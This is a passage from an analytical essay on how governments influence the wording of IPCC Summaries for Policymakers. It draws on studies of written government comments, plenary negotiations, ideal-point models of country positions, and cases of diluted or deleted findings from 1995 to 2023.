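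Crippa and Bayer had assistants check 3,646 government comments by hand against the revised 2022 text. About 31 percent had led to some change, on a generous definition that counted any attempt to address the point, and 8 percent had led to a deletion. In one accepted comment, a government questioned a chart caption on electricity from wind and solar power. The draft had explained in general terms that these sources have a smaller share of the electricity market than of generating capacity. The revision added that wind produces about twice as much electricity as solar panels for the same installed capacity. In another, a government asked for the word "potential" to be deleted. Requests like these can make a text more precise, so the 31 percent figure measures how often comments led to changes and would greatly overstate how often they weakened the text.

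Crippa and Bayer tested how readily IPCC authors accept requests to soften a sentence. They showed them six invented draft statements, each with a comment from a named government requesting milder or more qualified wording. One comment was a request to reduce "high confidence" to "medium-to-high confidence", a term that doesn't exist on the IPCC scale. Another was an objection to the word "must" in a sentence on cutting emissions from coal, gas and oil. The 167 participating authors agreed to change the text in roughly half of 966 decisions, and the nationality of the government made no reliable difference for academic authors. In a real review, they would have had colleagues with them and a chapter to cite, either of which could make them more likely to refuse. The result still suggests that scientists are fairly likely to accept a polite request for a caveat, even when no government can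 block the text.

### April 2014: country groups and international cooperation

The clearest documented losses occurred at the plenary that approved the 2014 summary on cutting emissions. The approved version left out three figures and ten panels that were in the draft. According to Mach and colleagues, these showed greenhouse gas emissions with countries grouped by region or income. Stavins's section on international cooperation shrank by 66 percent.

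The groupings were contentious because they differed from the climate convention's division of countries into developed and developing. A chart by income separates middle-income countries such as China from much poorer ones, which draws attention to where emissions have been rising. Bayer and Crippa present the deletion as successful government influence, citing a 2014 article in *Science* by Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx. They think governments very probably feared that the groups would become a precedent for obligations to cut emissions or provide money.

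Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha drew a different lesson in *Science* the same year. As Mach and colleagues describe their position, scientists and governments should work together more on future summaries, with less effort to insulate the science from politics. On this view, the choice of how to group countries has political consequences even if the data are accurate, and authors should expect the countries concerned to challenge it.

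The two readings differ on what the authors could have done differently, but under both, the summary lost information. Even if income groups were a loaded choice, the plenary approved a summary without the comparison instead of replacing them with a better grouping. This is dilution by omission, and it occurred where bargaining theory predicts.

The material remained in the underlying report. The technical summary still contains charts of emissions by income group and a blunter statement that the Kyoto Protocol had limited effects on global emissions because some countries did not ratify it, some did not meet their commitments, and the commitments covered only part of the world economy. The approved SPM states that the protocol "offers lessons" on participation, implementation, flexibility mechanisms and environmental effectiveness, but does not specify those lessons. The authors had marked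 the blunter finding as having low agreement among experts, which gave delegates a scientific reason for caution as well as a political one.

### March 2023: fossil fuels and meat

The SPM of the Sixth Assessment's Synthesis Report is harder to judge, because governments had already considered much of the material. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in 2023 that the authors had taken the draft, "often verbatim", from reports produced earlier in the cycle. Delegates still had to agree on which elements were the most critical messages for policymakers. The dispute was therefore partly about what to include, and a sentence could be left out of the final text even if nobody contested its truth.

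Several countries lobbied to soften or remove references to the environmental harm from burning fossil fuels and eating meat, and to add support for technologies that capture carbon dioxide. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* cites news reports that producer countries often succeeded, with changes that "directly contradict scientific evidence". EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* also concludes that large emitters and fossil fuel producers weakened the message. EcoWatch drew on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which it describes as the only media outlet allowed to observe the session, so its article is an interpretation of that record rather than a separate firsthand account.

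In the written review of the 2022 summary, Argentina asked the authors to replace "plant-based diets" with "low carbon options", and Crippa and Bayer recorded no resulting change. The synthesis report's SPM, approved in March 2023, refers to "sustainable healthy diets". A chapter of the 2022 report on cutting emissions is far more specific and identifies a switch to plant-based diets as the largest emissions cut available from changing what people consume. The finding remains in the underlying report, while the synthesis summary uses a phrase that every livestock exporter can accept. That phrase is vaguer than the chapter's finding, but the charge that it contradicts the chapter seems too strong.

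The evidence on fossil fuels is more mixed. The approved summary retains, with high confidence, the finding that emissions from existing fossil fuel infrastructure would exceed the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C "without additional abatement". Few statements in the document are more awkward for an oil producer. The qualification leaves room for carbon capture, as those producers wanted, but it also makes the claim more exact, as does the footnote on "unabated" fossil fuels. A delegation seeking the weakest wording that all governments would accept would have tried to remove the whole sentence, and any attempt to do so failed.

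The 2023 dispute also complicates a prediction from bargaining theory that governments will resist new findings more than those they have already approved. Much of the disputed text was not new, and earlier approval did not protect it from a new challenge, at least when delegates had to decide what to include in a much shorter document.

### How readers take weaker words

Whether a lowered term does harm depends on how readers interpret it. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues showed IPCC sentences to members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages and asked what probabilities they conveyed. People placed the terms closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, interpreting "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable than the official scale allows. Printing the numerical range beside the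 word brought their answers closer to the official meaning and helped them distinguish the terms. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues add that a reader's linguistic background can also affect interpretation.

If readers already interpret every term as closer to the middle of the probability scale, diluting "very likely" to "likely" will change their beliefs by less than the official scale implies. But these readers already underestimated the original claim, and the weaker term makes them underestimate it further. Removing a number should do more damage than changing a word, because the number showed readers how to interpret the word.

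Hedges also affect whether people believe a text. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) reviews experiments in which words such as "perhaps" and "might" made arguments seem less sound and less persuasive, and their authors less credible. But readers trusted descriptions of medical research more when they contained hedges, possibly because readers expect honest researchers to admit uncertainty. An IPCC summary is more like a medical paper than a debating speech, so the general result may not carry over, and a few well-placed caveats could even make an SPM more convincing.

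Delegates and ministers may interpret forecasts differently from the general public. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, Valentina Bosetti and colleagues asked negotiators and other policymakers to estimate warming by 2100, showed them a summary of climate model forecasts, and asked again. The policymakers revised their estimates toward the forecasts but gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. They moved further toward the forecasts when the summary showed each model's estimate as well as the overall range. Business students who took the same test started with similar beliefs but ended closer to the forecasts, and the format made no difference to them.

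That experiment varied how numbers were presented but not how strongly findings were worded, so it is indirect evidence on dilution. It suggests that detail shifts the beliefs of the IPCC's most important readers more than a bare range does. The 2014 plenary removed detail along with the country-group figures. If negotiators give even a full set of forecasts less weight than their own prior views, a change from "high" to "medium" confidence probably changes few of their minds. The change may matter more when governments cite the sentence in later negotiations.

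## Records of which governments object, and to what

Comparing two versions of a summary shows what changed, but not which government asked for the change or what it stood to gain. Researchers have two kinds of record for that. The IPCC publishes governments' written comments on the final draft of an SPM and names the government that sent each one. The public learns what delegates then say in the plenary mainly from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service run by a non-governmental organisation, in documents such as its *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023).

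*The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (Hai, 2025) describes several written government comments on the 2022 SPM on cutting emissions. China asked to replace "the phase-out of fossil fuels" with wording about phasing down unabated coal power and phasing out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies. Saudi Arabia and India wanted the phrase removed. The approved summary uses "phase-out" only once, in reference to emissions-intensive facilities. In December 2023, the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over the UN climate talks, claimed there was "no science" behind the demand to phase out fossil fuels to keep warming below 1.5°C. A spokesperson later said the UAE was "quoting the science".

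Hai argues that the claim relied partly on the IPCC summary, which fossil fuel producers had already successfully lobbied to change. Bargaining theory assumes that governments fight over a sentence because others may cite it later. In this case, a government seems to have benefited from an omission. But showing how often objections follow national interests takes a much larger set of cases than this one episode.

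### Taking sides in the plenary

Hai collected 574 statements from six SPMs, one from each working group in each of the Fifth and Sixth Assessment cycles. Hai left out the synthesis reports because they repeat earlier statements, so the sample does not cover the March 2023 dispute over fossil fuels and meat. For each statement, Hai recorded which governments the Earth Negotiations Bulletin named as asking for a change and which as opposing it. On one statement in the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, India and Saudi Arabia proposed a change, and New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Canada and Ireland opposed it. Hai counted the first two as against the draft wording, the other four as for it, and all other governments as abstaining.

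An ideal-point model uses these records to place countries and draft statements on the same line. The model assumes that a government defends statements close to its own position, tries to change those far away, and stays silent on those at a middle distance. It then estimates the positions that best fit what governments did. If India and Saudi Arabia repeatedly ask for changes that Canada and Ireland oppose, India and Saudi Arabia will end up close together and far from the other two. Hai set the scale by fixing Saudi Arabia at −1 and Germany at 1.

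The model does not establish what the line represents, so Hai compared the positions of the 86 countries in the data with two of their characteristics. The first was total greenhouse gas emissions, because large emitters might want weaker findings than the countries most vulnerable to climate change. The second was a measure of each country's attitude to a US-led international order, which earlier researchers had derived from votes in the UN General Assembly.

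UN voting explains 48 percent of the variation in positions that emissions leave unexplained, and emissions explain 13 percent of the variation that voting leaves unexplained. On its own, voting explains about 42 percent of the total variation and emissions less than 5 percent. Countries that industrialised early, such as the United States, are at one end of the line, and emerging economies with large emissions, such as India, are at the other.

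Most recorded conflict is therefore between large emitters, and Hai interprets it as a dispute over who should pay to cut emissions. Emerging economies want a summary to stress historical emissions, which came mostly from countries that industrialised early. The early industrialisers prefer it to stress current emissions, which are growing fastest elsewhere. The deletion of the country-group charts in 2014 fits this pattern.

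It also complicates the bargaining model, which ranked versions of a sentence from weak to strong. Two governments that each want a sentence to single out the other cannot both be placed on that scale, because neither wants a weaker statement in general. They may both accept only wording that singles out nobody, in which case readers lose the comparison between countries even though no government opposed comparisons as such.

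The ranking of the two conflicts depends heavily on how the model treats governments that rarely speak. It places them near the middle, but Hai acknowledges that this more likely reflects small delegations than moderate views. A vulnerable country may want much stronger text but lack the staff to ask for it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin also sometimes names a few countries "and others", and Hai has to leave out the unnamed ones. According to Bayer and Crippa, small island states often let one country speak for the group, so one name in the record can represent many governments.

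Each of these gaps probably hides more conflict between large emitters and vulnerable countries than among large emitters, which can usually afford to send enough people. The 48 and 13 percent therefore describe only the positions governments expressed, and large emitters and vulnerable countries could differ more in what they actually want.

Researchers also have little to check the Bulletin against, and its reports condense a week of line-by-line argument. If two delegations agree on a sentence in the corridor, the report may give the agreed wording without recording who conceded. The plenary record leaves out changes that governments had already obtained through written comments.

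### Certain and uncertain findings

Large emitters that are otherwise opponents, such as the United States and China, would gain from weaker findings, but Hai argues that they can act together only when the science is uncertain. Suppose scientists are unsure how much the planet will warm if carbon dioxide doubles. A summary that emphasises this uncertainty weakens the case for large cuts in emissions, which benefits both countries because there is a smaller burden to divide. Once the estimate is firm, neither can easily cast doubt on it, and they are left to argue with each other over how to divide the burden.

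To test this, Hai scored each pair of countries on each statement: 100 if they took the same side, −100 if they took opposite sides, and 0 if they did not interact. Hai also rated each statement's uncertainty from 1 to 4 using the IPCC's calibrated language. "Very high confidence" and "virtually certain" count as 1, while "low confidence" and "about as likely as not" count as 4.

Countries that vote differently at the UN disagree more often, but the effect is smaller for uncertain statements. In the version with the most controls, the coefficient for UN voting distance is −0.265, and its interaction with uncertainty is 0.030, with a standard error of 0.014. The interaction is 0.029 without controls for such things as trade, geography and alliances. Hai's text calls it negative, but the results table gives a positive number, which is the sign the argument requires. The effect of voting distance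 at each level is −0.265 plus 0.030 times the uncertainty rating:

| Uncertainty rating | Example of IPCC language | Change in agreement score per standard deviation of UN voting distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very high confidence | −0.235 |
| 2 | High confidence | −0.205 |
| 3 | Medium confidence | −0.175 |
| 4 | Low confidence | −0.145 |

The effect shrinks by more than a third from the top to the bottom of the table, but all the values are tiny on the scale of −100 to 100 because most pairs of countries never interact on most statements. Over 574 statements, a score of −0.235 amounts to about 1.3 extra disagreements, and −0.145 to about 0.8. Even the United States and Saudi Arabia, which speak often, took the same side on only 14 statements and opposite sides on 22. For the pairs furthest apart in UN voting, the model predicts a score 0.37 higher on the most uncertain statements than on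 the most certain. For the United States and Saudi Arabia, that would mean about two fewer disagreements.

Hai calls this result "only suggestive". The other half of the prediction was that uncertain statements would produce more conflict between large and small emitters, but the coefficient for that interaction was −0.0008, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hai suggests that this conflict was too rare in the data to detect a change. All six summaries date from 2013 or later, when the central findings were already firm, so they offer no comparison with the early 1990s, when governments could still dispute whether humans were warming the climate.

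Hai also did not directly observe the most important step in the argument, that large emitters use uncertainty to weaken findings together. A pair's score rises equally whether both governments attack a sentence or both defend it, and it moves towards zero if they stop arguing. The main regression includes all pairs, not just pairs of large emitters. Joint weakening is still a plausible explanation of the pattern. If it does occur, it could be hard to find in a record of disputes, because powerful governments that agree have less to argue about. That possibility matters for a subject as unsettled as AI and biological weapons.

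### Who comments in writing

Written comments come with a page and line number and do not depend on a reporter's notes. Bayer and Crippa studied all the comments on the draft 2022 Summary for Policymakers on cutting emissions. Governments and the European Union had sent 4,954 comments on 43 pages, or about 115 per page. The researchers removed the EU's comments and those they could not match to a passage, which left 4,347 from 42 governments. They then divided the draft into 40 parts, treating each figure and table as a separate part.

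The study does not appear to have been published in a journal yet. Crippa and Bayer still listed it as a working paper in January 2026, and the University of Strathclyde's record of the paper named no journal in August 2026. The Climate Social Science Network lists a related study of how governments engage in approval meetings as forthcoming in *PLOS ONE*.

Governments chose which parts to comment on. They sent an average of about four comments on each part, but the median was one, and in about four cases out of ten a government sent none. Bayer and Crippa tested whether national interests explained these choices, starting with oil. They measured each country's dependence on oil by the estimated value of its oil wealth per person. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with 1.24 more comments on each part (95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 2.15), nearly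 a third of the average.

| Country | Oil capital per person | Predicted comments on each part | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | $30 | 3.25 | 3.23 to 3.27 |
| Denmark | $2,950 | 4.64 | 3.72 to 5.79 |
| Norway | $38,470 | 8.56 | 4.73 to 15.51 |
| Saudi Arabia | $174,300 | 12.73 | 5.52 to 29.34 |

These predictions come from the simplest version of the model. The association remained when the researchers accounted for national income, emissions, scientific output and the size of the delegation at the later plenary. They do not claim to have proved that oil caused the comments. The interval for Saudi Arabia is wide because few countries have that much oil. Oil wealth was a better predictor of how many comments a government sent than of whether it commented on a part at all.

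Oil also does not explain which governments comment most overall. In the slightly smaller set of comments that Crippa and Bayer analysed, the United States sent 540, France 393, the United Kingdom 381 and Germany 241, while Saudi Arabia sent 202. The first four together account for about 43 percent of the total. Bayer and Crippa point out that such countries may produce oil or be home to large oil companies. That is a broad definition of an oil interest, and the four also have large economies and many scientists. In the full model, countries that published more scientific research also sent more comments.

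The subjects governments comment on are more telling than the number of comments, because a large staff might explain a high number but not a preference for particular passages. Three parts of the draft dealt mainly with capturing and storing carbon dioxide, a possible way for heavy industry to cut its emissions, and four dealt mainly with farming, forestry and land use. Bayer and Crippa found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a country's industrial output raised the probability of a comment on the carbon-capture parts by about 40 percentage points. The same increase in agricultural output had a similar effect for the land-use parts. Higher beef consumption raised the probability of commenting on land use by about 15 points.

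The 40-point figures probably overstate the role of interest, because they come from models without controls, and total industrial or agricultural output partly measures a country's size. But in models that control for wealth and scientific capacity, industrial countries still focused particularly on the carbon-capture passages, and farming countries on the land-use passages. This supports bargaining theory's prediction that governments with something to lose will concentrate on the sentences that affect them.

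### Requests for stronger text

Small island states also have a lot to lose, but from climate change itself. Saint Kitts and Nevis, Jamaica and Saint Lucia all comment heavily despite their size. Bayer and Crippa estimate that being a small island state raises the probability of commenting on carbon capture by about 15 percentage points, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. They see the islands' national interest as almost identical to ambitious climate action. Counting every comment as pressure to weaken the text would therefore misclassify some of the strongest supporters of climate action as obstructors.

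Two comments on the same sentence show why it is hard to judge whether a government's edit would strengthen or weaken the text. The draft stated that industry could move towards net zero partly by capturing and storing "remaining CO2", meaning what was left after other measures. Norway asked to delete the words "for remaining CO2". Saint Lucia asked for a mention, at least in a footnote, of the technology's possible drawbacks. Norway's edit would shorten the sentence and give carbon capture a larger role. Saint Lucia's would add a caveat that makes it harder to use carbon capture as a reason to delay other cuts. A program that counted qualifications would probably classify Saint Lucia as the government trying to weaken the text.

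Jamaica asked why one chart included only coal and gas, and warned that leaving out oil could mislead readers. Iran also asked for more, even though it produces oil. In the IPCC's *Final Government Distribution Comments* on the latest physical-science SPM, it complained that the report focused on results and consequences and needed conclusions on the sources of climate change. The request could reflect the conflict between emerging and older economies that Hai describes, since a fuller account of sources could draw attention to historical emissions.

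None of these examples shows how common requests for stronger text are. Bayer and Crippa recorded where and how often governments commented, but not whether each comment would strengthen or weaken the draft. They also deliberately leave motives open, since some governments want a global report to reflect local conditions and others want to obstruct. Their results are good evidence that national interests influence what governments try to change, but do not show whether governments push, on balance, for stronger or weaker text.

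They also count attempts, whether or not the text changed. Saudi Arabia objected to a statement that, without stronger policies, emissions would rise and lead to median warming of 2.4 to 3.5°C by 2100. It called the language "policy prescriptive" and asked for a rewrite. India asked for another passage to say that deployment costs would be correspondingly higher. Crippa and Bayer recorded no change in response to either request, or to those from Norway and Jamaica. A government whose written request is refused can try again at the plenary, where it has a veto.

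### Authors and their home governments

Crippa and Bayer examined success more directly by asking whether authors favour the government of the country where they work. Each passage in an SPM lists the chapters that support it, so Crippa and Bayer could identify the authors responsible for answering each comment. For example, the American question about a chart caption on wind and solar power concerned two chapters with 24 authors. Three worked at American universities, so academics from the commenting country made up 12.5 percent of the group.

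The analysis compares comments on the same passage and adjusts for each country's average success rate, because a country with many scientists may write better comments. The predicted probability that a comment was accepted was 43 percent when the author team included no academics working in the commenting country, and 63 percent when they made up about a third of the team. Both figures are above the overall acceptance rate of 31 percent, so the 20-point difference is more informative than either figure. The predicted probability that a comment led to a deletion also rose, from 4 to 8 percent, but the evidence for that increase is weaker.

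Authors who worked for ministries, companies or other international organisations showed no reliable favouritism. Crippa and Bayer see this as evidence against direct government pressure, which should work best on a government's own employees. They think academics are responding to career incentives, because governments make prestigious appointments and influence which subjects receive research funding. In their survey of 225 IPCC authors, about a quarter named future academic or political appointments among their reasons for taking part. Almost half had faced a conflict between protecting the report's scientific integrity and promoting their own research, or had heard colleagues describe one.

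Factors other than favouritism could explain this. Academics know the research on their own country best and may recognise more quickly that their government's point is correct. A government may also consult its national experts before commenting, in which case authors would be reading suggestions that they or their colleagues helped to write. The researchers found that governments were no more likely to comment on passages written by their own academics. This makes it less likely that governments aimed their comments at sympathetic readers, but it does not show why the comments they did send were more successful.

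The effect did not appear among academics in the experiment with invented comments, but the experiment may have been too small to detect it. Crippa and Bayer estimate that they would have needed about 400 participants instead of 167. Among the 19 participants who worked outside universities and research institutes, a comment from their own government was about 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. Crippa and Bayer suggest that people avoid looking biased when they decide alone and have no underlying report to justify their choice. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

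If the effect is real, it helps countries with many scientists rather than the most reluctant governments. The United States had 23 authors on the 2022 report and the United Kingdom had 19, and their governments could use that advantage to obtain stronger or weaker text. Unlike a veto, this influence depends on persuasion, because authors can refuse any comment in the written review. Having colleagues among the authors may help a government persuade them, but Belgium and Saint Lucia also had high acceptance rates with few or no authors of their own.

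## What participants report, and how cautious scientists are unprompted

Written comments show what a government wanted, but only someone who was present can describe how the sentence then changed and why the authors agreed. Authors, chairs and delegates have published many such accounts, although most of them had a stake in the outcome. Social scientists have also studied the process firsthand. Hannah Hughes observed approval sessions and interviewed participants for *The Politics of Approval*. *Inside the IPCC* (2024), by O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues, follows the sixth assessment through twelve meetings of lead authors, which the IPCC had never before opened to research observers, and more than 200 interviews. De Pryck is one of the book's four authors, so it is not independent of her own chapter on approval.

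### How wording changes in the room

In February 2022, governments met online to approve the summary on climate impacts. One section dealt with "overshoot", in which warming passes 1.5°C and later falls back. As O'Reilly and colleagues describe it, China said there was too little data to assess the effects and asked to remove the 1.5°C threshold from several sentences. Richer countries and small island states refused. A contact group met over four days without agreement, and when the text returned to the plenary, China was soon alone in its position.

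Someone then suggested recording the disagreement in a footnote, and delegates argued about whether to name China in it. They eventually settled on caveats, at least one of which was probably fair. One sentence now begins with an acknowledgment that model-based assessments of overshoot are limited. A footnote explains why the authors have high confidence in another statement despite limited evidence. A third change made 1.5°C an example, with the words "additional warming, e.g., above 1.5°C". But China, with a veto and no allies, failed to weaken the section's headline, which still states with high confidence that passing 1.5°C brings additional severe risks.

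Five weeks later, the summary on cutting emissions lost a chart of investment flows because the United States would not accept sorting countries into developed and developing, while China wanted to keep the distinction. The authors offered a version without the categories, but China vetoed it. The co-chair then dropped the chart, complaining that they might have lost it over four words. A few hours before the session closed, the United States accepted the chart and recorded its objection in the minutes. The chart stayed out of the summary, but it appeared in the technical summary and, in edited form, in the longer part of the 2023 synthesis report. One participant blamed the online format, because nobody could take the Chinese delegates aside and ask what the problem was.

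That session ran more than 40 hours over schedule, and the one for the 2023 synthesis report ran 49 hours over, with two sleepless nights. "At 4 am you just say yes," one author told the researchers. Another wondered whether they had given in too much on one or two points where the evidence was good enough to hold firm. A third thought some governments were delaying on purpose because they knew everyone would eventually be desperate to finish. Authors can only guess at such motives, but the rules reward delay, since delegates may speak as often as they like and nothing passes without agreement.

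Delay also favours large delegations. In Hughes's records, 177 countries attended at least one approval of a synthesis report, and 104 of them sent a single delegate on average. One person can't follow two contact groups at once or negotiate through several nights. By the end of the 2023 session, many delegates from developing countries had gone home. Alliances help small island states, which can divide the meetings among themselves. A delegation can also skip a contact group as a tactic, then reject the group's wording in the plenary on the grounds that it took no part.

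Critics often accuse developing countries of obstruction. An author interviewed for *Inside the IPCC* said instead that richer countries supply most of the authors and shape the report as it is written, so poorer ones have to make their case at the end. Some of their objections, though not necessarily all, may correct an imbalance in the chapters.

Authors have also resisted pressure from governments. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 synthesis report, recalls that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. According to De Pryck, the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed on a text the next day. Resignations would have embarrassed the governments, which needed the scientists' names on the summary, but authors can't threaten to resign over every change in wording.

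### Two disputes from draft to outcome

Two older disputes can be followed more closely, because participants or reporters recorded the wording at several stages.

| Summary | Authors' wording | What objectors wanted | Approved wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science, 1995 | "More convincing evidence" of a human effect on climate | "Some preliminary evidence" | "More convincing recent evidence" |
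| Physical science, 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests human influence on global climate" | Something weaker than "balance of evidence" | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" |
| Impacts, 2007 | "Very high confidence" that climate change is affecting many natural systems | "High confidence" | The statement with no confidence term |

In *Madrid 1995* (2008), John Houghton recalls co-chairing the meeting that approved the first two sentences. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected and asked for the word "preliminary". Their request had some basis, because the draft chapter used that word about the same kind of study. Delegates debated the word for an hour and a half. Everyone else who spoke thought the chapter's evidence was stronger than that, and the delegates kept "more convincing", with a footnote recording the two countries' dissent.

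Delegates spent over an hour on the second sentence. They considered "appreciable", "detectable" and "measurable" before a British delegate proposed "discernible", to spontaneous applause. "Appreciable" would have implied that the influence was fairly large, whereas "discernible" means only that scientists can detect it. The approved sentence is therefore weaker than one alternative but no weaker than the draft, which also didn't say how large the influence was. It also went much further than the IPCC's 1990 conclusion that unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more, even though two determined opponents had a veto.

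Houghton concluded that the meeting made no unsatisfactory compromises and that the text was clearer and more accurate than the draft. Kevin Trenberth, a lead author, remembers it very differently in *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final (Fifth) Plenary*. He writes that the Saudis and Kuwaitis stayed away from the small drafting groups and then offered endless amendments in the plenary. The interpreters left at about 8 p.m., and about a third of the delegates followed because they could no longer take part. By the end, only about 30 percent of the countries remained. He claims that Houghton panicked and that in the last few hours "all of the wording was that of the Saudies".

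That can't be literally true if a British delegate supplied "discernible" at a late stage, as Houghton says. But Trenberth gives an example that Houghton leaves out. His heading for a section on aerosols, the fine particles that reflect sunlight, was "Anthropogenic aerosols tend to mask global warming". Most people favoured it, but the approved version said that aerosols "tend to produce negative radiative forcings". Both are correct, but a minister would learn only from the first that pollution has been hiding some of the warming.

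Houghton was responsible for the meeting and wrote thirteen years later, when the "discernible" finding had become famous and later reports had confirmed it. Trenberth wrote just after losing several arguments, including the one over his own heading. Their accounts are compatible if the most closely watched sentences survived while less prominent text became vaguer. They also disagree about the footnote. Houghton says the two countries asked to withdraw it, while Trenberth says that after the meeting someone challenged the naming of countries on procedural grounds.

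Critics outside the meeting accused the IPCC of the opposite fault. Before the meeting, several governments, above all the United States, had pointed out that the draft chapter's opening summary did not fully match its conclusions, and the authors revised it afterwards. In June 1996, the physicist Frederick Seitz accused them in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review. Houghton and two colleagues replied that the authors had followed the rules.

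The 2007 dispute took place in Brussels, at a session with 366 participants, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007). In that assessment, unlike later ones, the IPCC attached odds to its confidence terms. "Very high confidence" meant at least nine chances in ten, and "high confidence" meant about eight in ten. Joel Smith, a drafting author, said in a press report reposted by van Houcke (2007) that China and Saudi Arabia wanted the lower term. The drafters offered to move "very high confidence" to a footnote. The Daily Illini's *Climate report predicts poorest will suffer most from global warming changes* (2007) describes an hours-long deadlock, which ended when the United States proposed deleting the confidence term.

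Fox News' *Scientists* reports that the lead author Cynthia Rosenzweig protested and walked out when the objectors seemed likely to win, before the American compromise ended the dispute. Hughes notes that accounts of the walkout differ. Rosenzweig and colleagues later published their evidence in *Attributing physical and biological impacts to anthropogenic climate change* (2008), which reported significant changes on all continents and in most oceans. The paper supports the authors' position, but Rosenzweig was herself involved in the dispute.

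It is unclear whether the sentence became weaker. An earlier draft referred to "some oceans", according to a comparison by the campaign site DeSmog. The approved version refers to "most oceans" and states that observational evidence "shows" the effects. An ordinary reader might well find this more convincing than "very high confidence". But the approved version omits the authors' own measure of how sure they were, which would matter more to a specialist than to a newspaper reader.

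The same comparison shows a clearer loss that drew much less attention. The draft linked the growth of glacial lakes to a higher risk of outburst floods, while the approved summary mentioned only the growth. People living below such a lake would want to know about the flood risk. The comparison can't show why the phrase was removed. Martin Parry, the session's co-chair, acknowledged that delegates had cut some parts because they had run out of time.

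### Stavins's complaint and Field's defence

Robert Stavins's complaint about the 2014 summary on cutting emissions concerns a single section and a few hours of negotiation. The authors finished their draft on Monday. Governments reached it at about 10 p.m. on Friday, gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable wording, and approved the result at about 3 a.m. Stavins estimated that almost 75 percent of the text was cut. Mach and colleagues, who measured from an earlier draft, put the figure at 66 percent.

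He thought the delegates had an "irreconcilable conflict of interest", but he did not accuse them of bad faith. Several of them, perhaps most, were also negotiators in the UN climate talks, and the section assessed how well the agreements from those talks had worked. He was well placed to see this conflict because delegates explained their motives more openly in the contact group than in the plenary. He did not try to assess the rest of the summary, which he was in a poor position to judge. In Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, a follow-up he wrote after press reports had exaggerated his criticism, he added that governments had never inserted text into his section, only deleted it. He also credited approval with getting governments to agree formally that climate change is real and caused by human activity.

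The three co-chairs replied to Stavins in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014). They accepted his account of why text had been removed, but pointed out that the authors had agreed to the final version, which they considered scientifically credible. Agreement is a weak defence when authors believe, as Stavins did, that refusing would mean losing the whole summary. It does suggest that the remaining text was accurate, which Stavins never disputed.

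Chris Field co-chaired the 2014 assessment of impacts. He was responsible for its whole summary, so he had good reason to value the process that produced it. He told Inside Climate News that approval is the only place where scientists can "road test" their explanations. Delegates do sometimes find a sentence baffling, and an author who has to explain it may find better words. A summary of impacts is also easier to improve this way, because adding an example for one region takes nothing from another. Changing a judgement on whether the Kyoto Protocol worked is less likely to benefit every government. Field and Stavins could therefore both be right about the sections they knew best.

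Field also argues that governments take ownership of what they approve. After the Brussels session, he pointed out that all 120 countries involved, including Saudi Arabia and China, had approved the summary (DeSmogBlog, *Taking the Heat out of Global Warming*, 2007). In 2015, he and Vicente Barros called this shared ownership a key source of the reports' influence.

The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming was an early test of how far such ownership goes. After governments approved its summary, the United States stated for the record that approval did not mean it endorsed all of the findings. De Pryck recounts that at the UN climate conference later that year, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision "welcoming" the report. Ownership seems stronger for the basic science, which few governments now dispute openly at the climate talks. That history fits Field's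 argument, but the evidence itself also became much stronger over the same period, so approval can't be the only cause.

### Caution before any government objects

Participants in an approval session see how governments change the scientists' draft. They can't tell from this whether the scientists had already understated the danger when they wrote it.

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier projections with later observations and concluded that climate scientists had underestimated change more often than they had exaggerated it. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to scientists' professional values of restraint and scepticism, which lead them to hold dramatic results to a higher standard than dull ones. One of their examples, the loss of ozone over the Arctic, comes from a field in which governments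 do not approve the scientific assessments line by line. If the example is sound, scientists can be cautious in this way even when governments have no veto.

Ice sheets are the most important case. In 2007, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. This range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, which the IPCC thought were too poorly understood to estimate. The summary disclosed the omission and warned that higher values were possible. But Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that policymakers would remember the numbers but not the missing risk. Their complaint was about consensus among scientists. When experts can't agree on how likely an extreme outcome is, a process that seeks agreement tends to leave it out, even though it may matter most to someone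 building a sea wall.

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer later interviewed authors and examined IPCC documents to learn why the 2007 report offered no projection for the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012) traces the decision partly to new observations that had reduced confidence in the models, and partly to how the IPCC selected authors and divided the work between them, neither of which required a government to object. However, these studies share several authors, and Jessica O'Reilly also led *Inside the IPCC*. Much of the evidence that scientists are cautious unprompted therefore comes from a small group of researchers.

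Later measurements partly support that case. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012), in *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011*, found that sea level had been rising by about 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, while the IPCC's best estimate was 2.0. Temperatures had risen about as projected. A general habit of caution should have affected both projections, so the sea-level shortfall is probably partly due to the difficulty of modelling ice.

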